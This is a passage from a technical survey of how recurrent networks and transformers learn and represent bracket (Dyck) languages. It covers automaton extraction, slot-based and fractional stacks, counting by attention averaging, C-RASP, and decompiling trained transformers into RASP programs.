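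The simplest way for a network to implement such a machine is to have one cluster of activation vectors per state, so that all prefixes with the same stack produce similar vectors. This is plausible with 15 states, because the training strings visit every state many times and training can shape what the network does after each one. It is implausible with ten trillion states, because a training set of 20 million symbols could visit at most one state in about 540,000, leaving the network untrained on the rest. If the network still closes brackets correctly on new stacks, its states must share some structure, such as a code for the top bracket that stays the same whatever is beneath it.

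### Extracting an automaton from a network

Researchers were looking for such clusters by the early 1990s. They hoped to turn a trained network into an explicit finite-state machine. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the method that Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles published in 1996:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of activations into boxes.
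2. Take the box that contains the network's initial state as the automaton's starting state.
3. From there, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet, see which box it lands in, and record a transition. Do the same from every new box until no more turn up.
4. Mark a box as accepting if the network accepts at the vector that first reached it.

Suppose a network has a single unit whose value is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 at depths 0, 1 and 2, and 0.6 once the string has broken a rule. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into four equal intervals, each value falls in a different interval and the procedure returns the correct automaton. With only two equal intervals, 0.1 and 0.4 fall together. An opening bracket then seems to leave the automaton in its accepting start state, so the extracted automaton accepts "(((" even though the network rejects it.

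Omlin and Giles used networks with eight hidden units. Dividing each unit's range into two intervals gives 256 boxes, but with 50 units it would give about 10^15. Other researchers avoided this growth by recording the vectors that the network produces on sample strings and grouping them into a chosen number of clusters. In both methods the researcher fixes the partition in advance, and the procedure cannot refine it if it is too coarse.

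Weiss and colleagues let the network's classifications determine how many states the automaton has. They use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns a finite-state machine through two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether a string belongs to the language, which they do by running the network on the string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails.

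Nobody can check a network on every string, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the second answer. They build another, rougher automaton by partitioning the network's activations, starting with one region, and explore the two automata in parallel. Two strings, such as "(" and "((", may fall in the same region but lead to different states of the proposed automaton. Some continuation, in this case ")", must then be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. The method runs "()" and "(()" through the network. If the network and the proposed automaton classify either string differently, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises the automaton. If they classify both strings the same way, the region was too large, and the method splits it.

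For each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small finite-state languages, the method extracted the correct machine in under two seconds. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) also reports faithful automata for all seven, obtained with a different technique. Balanced parentheses are harder because no finite-state machine can recognize them. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and one type of bracket, nested up to 11 deep. Every automaton L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata for both networks had reached depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With randomly sampled counterexamples, the automata reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. Clustering, with up to 100 clusters,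 gave automata roughly right to depth 3.

The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

A counter would produce this series of ever deeper automata, but so would a network with a separate cluster for each level. L* builds its automaton only from which strings the network accepts or rejects, and the activations only guide the search for counterexamples. The automaton therefore describes the network's behaviour compactly but does not show which mechanism produces it. The experiment also used only one bracket type, so it did not test memory for order. With two types, the automaton for depth 8 would have 511 live states instead of 9.

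### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), argued that extracted states may come from how the observer divides the activations. In automata theory, two configurations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and two activation vectors can be very close without meeting this condition. As an example, Kolen started a network with three state units and chaotic dynamics from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole range of its activity. Some transitions in a machine extracted from such a network will appear random however finely the observer partitions the activations, although the network is deterministic.

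He also argues that the partition can determine which class a language appears to belong to. For example, a dot moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record consists of runs such as rrrlll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Across dots of many speeds, these runs form a context-free language. If the observer adds a third region, c, the runs look like rrrccclll and the language becomes context-sensitive, although the dots move as before.

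The example depends on pooling many dots. With two regions, a single dot at a fixed speed produces at most three different runs, and a finite-state machine can describe those. The chaotic network also had hand-picked weights. Kolen showed that extraction can give misleading results, but not how often this happens for networks trained on formal languages.

One response was to change the network so that its states would be discrete. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, built clustering into training so that discrete states would form as the network learned. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the continuous internal values with a step function. Kolen commented that, with such methods, the network's actual dynamics may not matter to someone who only wants a finite-state machine and will then discard the network. The dynamics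 do matter to someone who wants to understand an ordinary network.

Casey (1996) showed in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its activations into separate regions, each with some width, as the online chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains. Methods for extracting automata from such networks therefore have real regions to find. Casey also argued that networks with noise in their state can perform only finite-state computations, and later corrected the proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

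This reply covers only networks that work like finite-state machines. Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that a network can represent an automaton's states as regions, but point out that networks also learn languages outside the finite-state class, through activations that keep moving instead of settling into regions. An LSTM's counter is a simple case, because any finite partition will eventually put two different counts in the same region. The early extraction studies also did not intervene on the activations to test whether moving them from one region to another changes the later outputs as the automaton predicts.

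### A stack in slots

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues showed how an LSTM can store a bounded stack without a separate code for each state. They divide its memory cell c into D slots, one for each level of nesting. Slot 1 holds the bottom of the stack, and empty slots contain zeros. The hidden state h contains only the top bracket, in the same slot position as in c, so the LSTM can use h at the next step to determine which bracket is on top and where the stack ends.

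To push an opening bracket, the network offers its code to every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first empty one. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the older brackets stay in place. To pop, the forget gate is 0 for the top slot and everything beyond it, which erases the top bracket, and the input gate is closed. The output gate then reveals the new top. On "([])" with three slots, the run is:

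| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in h | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | empty | empty | ( | ) |
| [ | ( | [ | empty | [ | ] |
| ] | ( | empty | empty | ( | ) |
| ) | empty | empty | empty | nothing | none |

Opening brackets are legal as long as slot D is empty, and the string may end when nothing is visible.

A simple recurrent network has no gates, so Hewitt and colleagues give it two copies of the stack space. One copy holds the stack shifted down for a push, and the other holds it shifted up for a pop. Each new symbol adds a large negative number to the copy that doesn't apply, which sets it to zero. This design uses twice as many units as the one for the LSTM.

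If each slot has one unit per bracket type, the LSTM needs D · k units. Binary codes are shorter, but a linear readout for one code may also respond to another. A readout that detects 01 by its second digit, for example, also responds to 11. Hewitt and colleagues therefore store each code together with its complement, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. A readout for 0110 scores 2 on its own code and at most 1 on any other. With a few constant units for the thresholds, the total is 3D⌈log₂ k⌉ − D units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

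For Dyck-(20,10), a full stack holds ten open brackets, each one of 20 types, so storing it takes 10 · log₂ 20 ≈ 43.2 bits. Including the shallower stacks gives 10.8 trillion states, which take 43.3 bits to distinguish. If each slot uses a whole number of bits, the stack takes 10 × 5 = 50 bits. The LSTM construction uses 3 · 10 · 5 − 10 = 140 units, whereas a network with one unit per state would need trillions.

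No method can use much less memory. With k bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of D, the network must distinguish all k^D full stacks, since each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A network with d units of p bits each has at most 2^(dp) configurations, so dp must be at least D log₂ k.

Hewitt and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits of 3 and 5. After training on 20 million tokens, all the LSTMs closed brackets with an error below 10^−4, on strings up to twice as long as any in training. The largest language has 34.6 billion live states, so the training data could have included at most one in 1,700, and the LSTM had only 100 units. This is good evidence that the LSTMs did not learn a separate, unrelated code for each state. It does not show that they used slots, because other codes could also exploit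 the regularity of the stack.

### A stack in a single number

The memory bound concerns bits, and a single unit can hold many of them. Two 32-bit numbers have more than enough room for the 43.3 bits of Dyck-(20,10). In a *fractional stack*, an idea that goes back to Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in the 1990s, the items are the digits of one number between 0 and 1. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, use a version in base 4. If the digit 1 stands for "(" and 3 for "[", the operations on the stored number g are:

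| Operation | New value of g |
|---|---|
| Push ( | g/4 + 1/4 |
| Push [ | g/4 + 3/4 |
| Pop ( | 4g − 1 |
| Pop [ | 4g − 3 |

On "([])", g goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.8125, 0.25 and back to 0. Dividing by 4 moves the older digits one place to the right and makes room for the new one. The top item is easy to read, because g is at least 3/4 when "[" is on top and below 1/2 when "(" is.

Every push takes up two more binary digits, so a 32-bit number can store only a few pushes. In their paper on counting, Weiss and colleagues put the limit at roughly 15. The standard 32-bit format allows slightly fewer because only 24 of its binary digits are significant, so after twelve pushes of "(", a thirteenth leaves the stored number unchanged. With 20 bracket types, each item needs at least 4.3 bits, and the number would be full after five pushes.

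The fractional stack also amplifies errors. Each pop multiplies g, including any error in it, by 4, so after nine pops the error is 262,144 times as large. The slot-based stack is much more stable, because its gates are at the ends of their ranges and each bracket stays in place until the network erases it. Weiss and colleagues doubt that training would find a construction as delicate as the fractional stack.

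Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any deterministic pushdown automaton. The precision it needs depends on the depth of the stack, not the length of the string, so a network with fixed precision can handle strings of any length if the stack depth stays within a limit.

### Memory in different architectures

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, ranked recurrent networks by how fast their memory can grow. They study *saturated* networks, whose weights are scaled up without limit so that every gate and tanh sits at an extreme value. For each architecture they ask how many configurations it can reach on strings of up to n symbols:

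| Architecture | Reachable configurations | Memory in bits | Comparable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tanh network, GRU | a fixed number | constant | finite-state machine |
| LSTM, QRNN | a power of n | proportional to log n | counter machine |
| Network with an external stack | exponential in n | proportional to n | pushdown automaton |

The QRNN, or quasi-recurrent network, resembles an LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few symbols and not on the hidden state. It can count, but the count cannot influence its next update. To recognize strings that start with a^n b^n and continue in any way, a network must detect that the counter has returned to zero and retain that fact while more symbols arrive. Merrill and colleagues prove that a saturated LSTM can do this and that a saturated one-layer QRNN cannot, however powerful the classifier that reads its final state. In their corrected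 experiments with ordinary networks trained on strings of 64 symbols, the one-layer QRNN was less accurate than the LSTM, consistent with the proof. To reject "())(", a bracket counter needs the same ability, because the count ends at zero after dropping below it.

By this ranking, an LSTM's memory grows too slowly for Dyck-2, where n opening brackets can form 2^n stacks. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reports a similar division among trained networks, with LSTMs solving counting tasks beyond the finite-state class. However, a network with an external stack failed to solve simple equations, although a stack should be enough for that task. If nesting depth is limited, every architecture in the table has enough memory in principle, so the ranking cannot show how a trained network stores a bounded stack.

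### What trained LSTMs do with nested brackets

Suzgun and colleagues' small LSTMs failed on Dyck-2, but Bhattamishra and colleagues obtained much better results after a wider search over training settings. They trained LSTMs on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with the same next-symbol task and all-or-nothing scoring. In one experiment the depth was unrestricted, and in another neither the training nor the test strings went deeper than 10. The percentages are averages over the five best settings:

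| Language | Any depth, 2–50 symbols | Any depth, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-3 | 97.3 | 54.0 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-4 | 97.8 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

Depth is evidently a bigger obstacle than length. In a third experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings up to 15 levels deep and tested them on deeper strings of the same lengths. Accuracy fell gradually with each additional level. An LSTM with exactly 15 slots would have failed on every string of depth 16, so the gradual fall is evidence against that design. It is consistent with a network that has a few spare slots, or with an encoding whose errors grow with depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest limited precision or an unstable encoding of the stack as the cause, but write that the exact mechanism is "not entirely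 clear".

Bhattamishra and colleagues also examined the LSTMs' internal states. A small classifier recovered the depth from the memory cell with 100% accuracy, which is weak evidence because depth is often easy to recover even from an untrained network. Ten more classifiers, one for each level, recovered the stack's contents from the hidden state, and still did so on strings of up to 150 symbols. But these classifiers were trained together with the LSTM, so the training rewarded a hidden state from which the stack was easy to read. An LSTM trained only to predict brackets might store the stack differently. For example, in Hewitt and colleagues' construction, only the top bracket can be read from the hidden state, so a classifier for the lower levels would fail.

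No intervention study appears to have confirmed the slot-based stack in a trained LSTM. An interchange intervention on a lower slot would be a demanding test. An experimenter would run the LSTM on "([" and "[[", then copy the activations of the units that supposedly make up slot 1 from the second run into the first. If the LSTM uses a slot-based stack, it should still predict "]" next, because the top bracket is the same. After reading that "]", it should predict "]" again instead of ")". This swap would not be possible with a fractional stack, which has no separate units for the lower bracket.

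### Networks with an external stack

Some researchers give the network a stack instead of relying on it to learn one. Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, studied a *controller* network that operates a separate stack. At each step the controller outputs a vector to push and two numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to push and pop. Items can therefore be partly on the stack. If the top item has a strength of 0.4 and the one below it a strength of 1, the controller reads 0.4 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. Because these operations vary smoothly, gradient descent can train the whole system.

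In one task the network had to predict closing brackets of two types. The training strings had at most 20 symbols, the test strings up to 110. Hao and colleagues compared an LSTM controller with a linear one, which has no memory of its own. In another task the network had to reverse a string of 0s and 1s, and the test strings were about twice as long as those in training. The median test accuracies over ten runs were:

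| Controller | External stack | Closing brackets | String reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 60.5% | not tested |
| Linear | yes | 80.3% | 100% |
| LSTM | no | 85.8% | 68.6% |
| LSTM | yes | 86.8% | 71.0% |

On reversal, the linear controller used the stack as intended, pushing every symbol and then popping them all. On brackets, the same kind of controller never popped. It improved on the version without a stack by using the top of the stack as general-purpose memory, which each push in effect overwrote. The LSTM controller gained almost nothing from the stack on either task. On reversal, it pushed and popped at a uniform rate throughout the string, which suggests that it relied on its own memory.

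Hao and colleagues attribute this to training examples that seldom require a full stack. In their bracket data, 43.8% of opening brackets were closed by the next symbol, and a rule with no memory could score 71.9% on the training strings. Gradual improvements to an approximate solution lower the training loss immediately, but a stack helps only once pushing, popping and reading all work together.

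Other networks with external memory have done better. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, some stack-augmented designs generalise well on Dyck languages, although they are hard to train. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which Deleu and Dureau trained Neural Turing Machines, which have a general-purpose external memory, on Dyck-1. The networks learned to imitate a stack, even though a single counter would have been enough.

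## How a transformer counts without a running counter

The networks in the last two sections update a memory with each symbol. A transformer has to recompute the depth at every position from all the tokens read so far. The simplest way is to average them. If an attention head gives every token the same weight, its output contains the proportion of each kind of token, and the depth follows from those proportions.

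### Depth from proportions

Let a stand for an opening bracket, b for a closing one, and BOS for the start marker that many experimenters put in front of each string. An attention head with equal scores for all tokens gives each of the n tokens so far a weight of 1/n. After "BOS a a b a" it averages five tokens, of which one is BOS, three are a and one is b, so the proportions are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The difference between the last two is 0.4, and dividing this by the proportion of BOS gives a depth of 2. The whole run is:

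| Token read | BOS | a | b | (a − b) / BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| a | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 2 |

The transformer doesn't have to do the division. After each attention step, it applies a small feed-forward network to every position separately, and this network can compare weighted sums. To check whether the depth is below 4, for example, the feed-forward network tests whether a − b is less than four times BOS.

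Every string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's proportion is always 1/n and shows how much a single token contributes to the average. Without it, "a" and "a a" would both average to 100% opening brackets, although their depths are 1 and 2. The average would still show whether any brackets are open, because the proportion of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets when some are open and equals it when none are. That is enough for Dyck-1, where the network only needs to know whether a closing bracket is legal and whether the string may end, but not for a language with a depth limit, where it must also forbid another opening bracket once the limit is reached.

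Averaging brings the values for neighbouring depths closer together as the string grows. One bracket changes the difference a − b by 1/n, which is 0.2 after five tokens but less than 0.007 after 150. (Two strings of the same length always differ in depth by an even number, so the gap at any one length is 2/n, but the network has to use the same thresholds at every length.) To turn such a small gap into a clear yes or no, the feed-forward network needs a very steep threshold and therefore large weights. The numbers also have to be precise enough to represent the gap, but Bhattamishra and colleagues note that averaging works for lengths exponential in the number of bits, so ten binary digits after the point would be enough for strings of roughly a thousand tokens.

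Uneven attention can make small errors add up in a transformer, as they do in an LSTM's counter, even though a transformer keeps no running total. Suppose a head gives each opening bracket 2% more weight than each closing one and the next layer doesn't correct for this. After 50 matched pairs, the surplus equals one whole bracket, and a balanced string looks as if a bracket were still open.

### Which counting languages transformers learned

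Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a single layer can do this kind of counting for Shuffle-k. Each bracket type gets its own pair of dimensions. An opening bracket contributes +1 to the first and −1 to the second, and a closing bracket does the reverse, so the average is the depth divided by the length in the first dimension and the negative of that in the second. They then trained small transformers, with up to four layers and 32 dimensions, to predict the legal next symbols in nine counting languages. They used the same all-or-nothing scoring as in the LSTM experiments.

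The table gives the percentage of the longest test strings that the models got right. These strings were up to three times as long as those in training. Each figure is an average over the five best training settings. A *position encoding* is a vector added to each token to mark its place in the string. Without one, a transformer gets information about order only from the rule that no position can attend to later ones.

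| Language | No position encoding | Absolute position encoding | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 93.0 | 63.3 | 100 |
| Shuffle-6 | 94.0 | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Boolean expressions, three operators | 99.8 | 51.3 | 99.7 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 100 | 5.3 | 97.8 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | 99.4 | 0 | 99.9 |

An average over all tokens can be computed without their positions. Adding position encodings made the results worse on almost every language, probably because the longer test strings contained positions that hadn't occurred in training.

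The researchers also looked inside the smallest networks that did well. The Shuffle-2 network spread its attention almost evenly over the tokens. Opening and closing brackets contributed values of similar size and opposite sign, and the output of the attention step correlated at about 0.99 with depth divided by length. Averaging predicts this correlation, but the correlation alone doesn't show that the network uses depth to produce its answers. Singh's ablations on Shuffle-6 give some evidence that transformers do use such depths, and a later section covers interventions on counts in more detail.

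The network trained on Boolean expressions counts slightly differently from the proof. These expressions are in prefix notation, and a counter can check them by starting at 1, adding one less than the number of arguments for each operator, and subtracting 1 for each truth value. On "∧ ~ 0 1", where ∧ takes two arguments and ~ takes one, the counter goes 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, reaching 0 when the expression is complete. In the proof, an operator with three arguments therefore contributes 2 and an operator with one argument contributes 0, but in the trained network the three-argument operator contributed almost three times as much as the one-argument operator. The two are compatible if each operator in the network contributes its full number of arguments and the network subtracts 1 later, since subtracting 1 from every token's contribution lowers the average by 1.

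This method failed on some languages. In Reset-Dyck-1, only the brackets after the last # have to balance. The string "a a # a b" is valid because "a b" follows the #, while "# a a a b" is not. Both strings contain the same tokens and end in the same one, so a single layer without position encodings must give the same output for both. One-layer transformers got only 45.1% of strings right at the training lengths, while two-layer ones got 100% right at those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings. With a second layer, the information the network passes on about a token can depend on the tokens before it.

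The transformers also failed on Dyck-(1,D) for every tested depth limit above 1. Without position encodings, they got 7.8% of Dyck-(1,2) strings right at the training lengths, because a run of opening brackets gives the same average whatever its length. With position encodings, they got 74.6% right at the training lengths but only 3.1% on longer strings. The LSTMs scored 100% on all these languages.

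The transformers also struggled with tasks that require counting in cycles, such as parity, on which they scored 68.7% at the training lengths and zero beyond them. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that transformers generalise to longer strings only for languages at the simplest level of the dot-depth hierarchy, which classifies finite-state languages and places Dyck-(1,D) at level D. Later work replaced this hypothesis with one based on counting.

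### C-RASP, a programming language for counting

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so a RASP program describes a procedure that a transformer could carry out. In 2024 Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP, a version built on counting. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the positions so far at which some condition holds, compare weighted sums of such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". A program for recognising Dyck-1 has five lines:

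1. opens(i) = the number of a's up to position i
2. closes(i) = the number of b's up to position i
3. broken(i) is true if closes(i) is greater than opens(i)
4. faults(i) = the number of positions up to i at which broken is true
5. accept if, at the last position, opens equals closes and faults is zero

On "abba" the program finds two a's and two b's by the end, but it rejects the string because there is a fault at the third symbol. A transformer would need two layers for this. The first layer averages the brackets, and its feed-forward network checks for a fault at each position. The second layer averages the results. The transformer can use proportions instead of counts because dividing both sides of a comparison by the length doesn't change the outcome.

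C-RASP has no way to take a remainder, so it can't express parity. It also can't pick out the most recent token of a given kind, which it would need to do to recognize flip-flop, the language in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. Counting the 0s and 1s doesn't show which came last. Counts of counts help with some strings, but no C-RASP program is correct for all of them.

### Do short programs predict length generalization?

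In 2024 Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that simple programs can solve in RASP-L, another restricted version of RASP. Their experiments supported this, but they had no proof and had not fully defined the language. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a proof for an idealised form of training in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*.

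For each length n, the imagined learner picks a transformer that gives the right output on every input up to length n/2, while keeping a complexity penalty close to its minimum. The penalty covers the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention between positions that depends on their distance. If a single procedure solves the task at all lengths and uses positions only in simple ways, such as looking back a fixed number of tokens or checking whether a position is odd or even, the penalty stays bounded. That leaves only finitely many possible procedures, and longer training inputs eventually rule out the wrong ones. From some length onwards, every transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs twice as long as those it had to fit. All C-RASP programs are procedures of this kind.

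Real training doesn't fit every possible input perfectly or minimise this penalty, although Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation has a similar effect to one part of it. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, so it can't show that a network trained on inputs of 50 symbols will work on inputs of 150. It assumes exact activations and allows perfectly sharp thresholds, which removes the difficulty of telling depths apart when they differ by 1/n.

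The experimental evidence is stronger than these assumptions might suggest. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises tests on a range of algorithmic tasks and formal languages, in which transformers generalised on the problems that C-RASP with simple position operations can express and failed to generalise on the others. The same account explains why transformers keep making occasional mistakes on flip-flop. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what such transformers can do, and discusses an extended version for tasks whose vocabulary grows. The guarantee for that version also depends on an idealised learner.

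The most recent test is *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026), which establishes exactly which finite-state languages C-RASP can express and gives an efficient algorithm that decides this for any given language. In experiments on a broad set of finite-state languages, whether C-RASP can express a language predicted length generalization better than any earlier classification.

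One example compares two languages that have very similar automata but on which transformers generalise very differently. Strings in the first consist of the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings in the second of ab and aabb. The difference appears when we track the balance, the number of a's minus the number of b's. In the first language the balance drops below zero only during bbaa, where it goes −1, −2, −1, 0, so each step from 0 to −1 comes with exactly one step from −1 to −2. A C-RASP program can count both kinds of step and check that the totals agree whenever the balance returns to zero. In the second language the balance rises to 2 in some blocks and not in others, so the totals don't have to agree, and an error can go unnoticed. For example, the valid string aabbaabb and the invalid string abaababb both have two steps from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 2.

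These results concern which tasks transformers learn to generalise on. A network could generalise on a task that has a short program without implementing that program.

### Extracting programs from trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the programs from the networks themselves, using a three-stage method they call decompilation.

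The first stage rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a version of RASP called D-RASP. A transformer's activations are sums of contributions from earlier parts of the network, and the program gives each contribution its own variable. For example, every token enters the network as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The token-with-token term becomes a table with one number for each pair of symbols. The result of an attention step becomes a list of proportions, one for each symbol, instead of a vector with up to 256 dimensions that have no obvious meaning.

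Layer normalisation gets in the way of this splitting. It is a standard operation that subtracts the mean from an activation vector x and divides by the vector's own standard deviation, so the effect of each contribution depends on all the others. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a fixed number:

(x − mean) / (standard deviation) · γ + β  becomes  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

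The rewritten program is exactly equivalent to the network if this replacement doesn't change what the network does, but the method fails if the behaviour changes too much.

The second stage prunes the program. A one-layer transformer with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, while a four-layer one with four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines. The researchers put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to shut off as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which is a form of ablation. To keep the task manageable, the method removes whole groups of lines before single ones. The one-layer and four-layer transformers had both learned to find the most frequent letter in a string, and their programs shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens and pick the letter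 with the highest proportion.

In the third stage, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and feed-forward steps with simple operations from a ready-made library, such as "attend to the previous position" or "attend equally to everything". This worked for 34% of the attention tables and 19% of the feed-forward steps in the final programs. The researchers interpreted the rest by examining their entries or their outputs for sample inputs.

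A program counted as a success if its predictions matched the network's at every position in at least 90% of test strings. The networks were small transformers with one, two or four layers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained them on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They used absolute position encodings but started each string at a random position, so that training covered all the encodings. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best.

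Of the 17 finite-state languages in the study, the networks generalised to longer strings on 14. The method extracted a program for 9 of those 14, and for none of the other 3. Not all of the nine programs involve counting:

| Language | What the extracted program does |
|---|---|
| Any number of 1s | always gives the same prediction |
| (10)*; a's, then b's, then c's, d's and e's | looks only at the current symbol |
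| a's and b's, then a d, then b's and c's | checks whether a d has occurred |
| 0*1*0*1* | uses two attention steps to detect earlier switches between 0 and 1 |
| (aa)* | compares the current position with that of BOS, to see whether the distance is even |
| Dyck-(1,2), Dyck-(1,4), Dyck-(1,12) | compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets |

Only the last row bears directly on bracket counting, and it covers three networks.

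### Programs for one bracket type with a depth limit

The shortest of the bracket programs is the one for Dyck-(1,4), from a network with one layer and two heads. It has four lines:

1. Average all tokens so far, with equal weight.
2. Apply a feed-forward step to the resulting proportions.
3. Use the output of that step as the score for each possible next symbol.
4. Predict that a symbol is legal if its score is positive.

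No operation in the library matched the feed-forward step, so the researchers worked out its rules from sample inputs. Another a is legal if a − b is less than 4 times BOS, b is legal if there are more a's than b's, and the string may end if the two are equal. For four prefixes of different depth, this gives:

| Prefix | BOS, a, b | a − b | 4 × BOS | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS a a b b | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | a, end |
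| BOS a a b a | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | a, b |
| BOS a a a | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 1 | a, b |
| BOS a a a a | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | b |

The program counts by averaging and uses the start marker as the scale. It matched the network on 99% of the test strings. The program never uses the position encodings, so the start marker is probably the main reason this network succeeded where those of Bhattamishra and colleagues had failed. The network got 98.3% of strings between 101 and 150 symbols right. At those lengths, an error of 0.01 in the proportions would be enough to confuse neighbouring depths.

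The nine-line program for Dyck-(1,2) is less tidy, although the language is simpler and the network has only one layer and one head. The attention step gives different weights to a and b, and those weights also depend on the current symbol, so the output is an uneven average rather than a plain set of proportions. The program compensates by combining this average with the current symbol and a fixed bias. It still matched the network on every test string, and the network made no errors on strings of up to 150 symbols. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues point out that such uneven weights may cause errors on much longer strings.

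The network for Dyck-(1,12) had four layers, but everything left in its 14-line program comes from the first. One head averages all tokens equally. A second gives extra weight to BOS and uneven weights to the brackets. Each head's output goes through its own feed-forward step, and the second step corrects some of the first one's mistakes. For instance, after "BOS a", the first step lowers the score of another a, which is legal, and the second raises it by much more. The program also averages the positions, but this only helps keep the network from predicting special symbols such as BOS.

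The method produced no program for Dyck-(1,3). The network got every test string right at all lengths, but its behaviour changed too much when the researchers replaced layer normalisation with its fixed version.

### Failed extractions

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues expected that only networks that generalise would contain short programs. They take the method's failures on the other networks as a sign that those networks rely on more entangled mechanisms, not as a weakness of the method. On their algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, the method worked on every network in their main comparison that generalised and on none that didn't.

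This view has some further support, because most of the networks that had resisted extraction still needed many of their connections when the researchers kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned connections. But part of the difficulty comes from how the researchers measured success. A program had to match the network on strings of up to 150 symbols, including lengths at which a network that fails to generalise may behave erratically. The researchers also tested six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor beyond them, requiring a match only up to 50 symbols, and three passed. The other three still failed, so their mechanisms seem hard to simplify even at lengths where they work well.

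The link between generalising and having an extractable program is also weaker when the researchers retrain the same design from different random starting weights. On one algorithmic task, they extracted programs from two of ten networks, although none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised, but they extracted programs from only seven.

Among the formal languages, only three networks failed to generalise, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. All three of their languages require counting in cycles of two or three, which C-RASP can't express. The five networks that generalised but yielded no program are more informative. In all five, the step that failed was replacing layer normalisation. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason, but they describe such cases as uncommon. Five out of 14 is a substantial share,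 though. One of the five learned flip-flop and got every test string right, perhaps because the tests included no especially hard cases. C-RASP has no program for flip-flop, so the failure to find one fits the theory. But the programs for limits of 2, 4 and 12 suggest that a short one should also exist for Dyck-(1,3), where the limit is 3.

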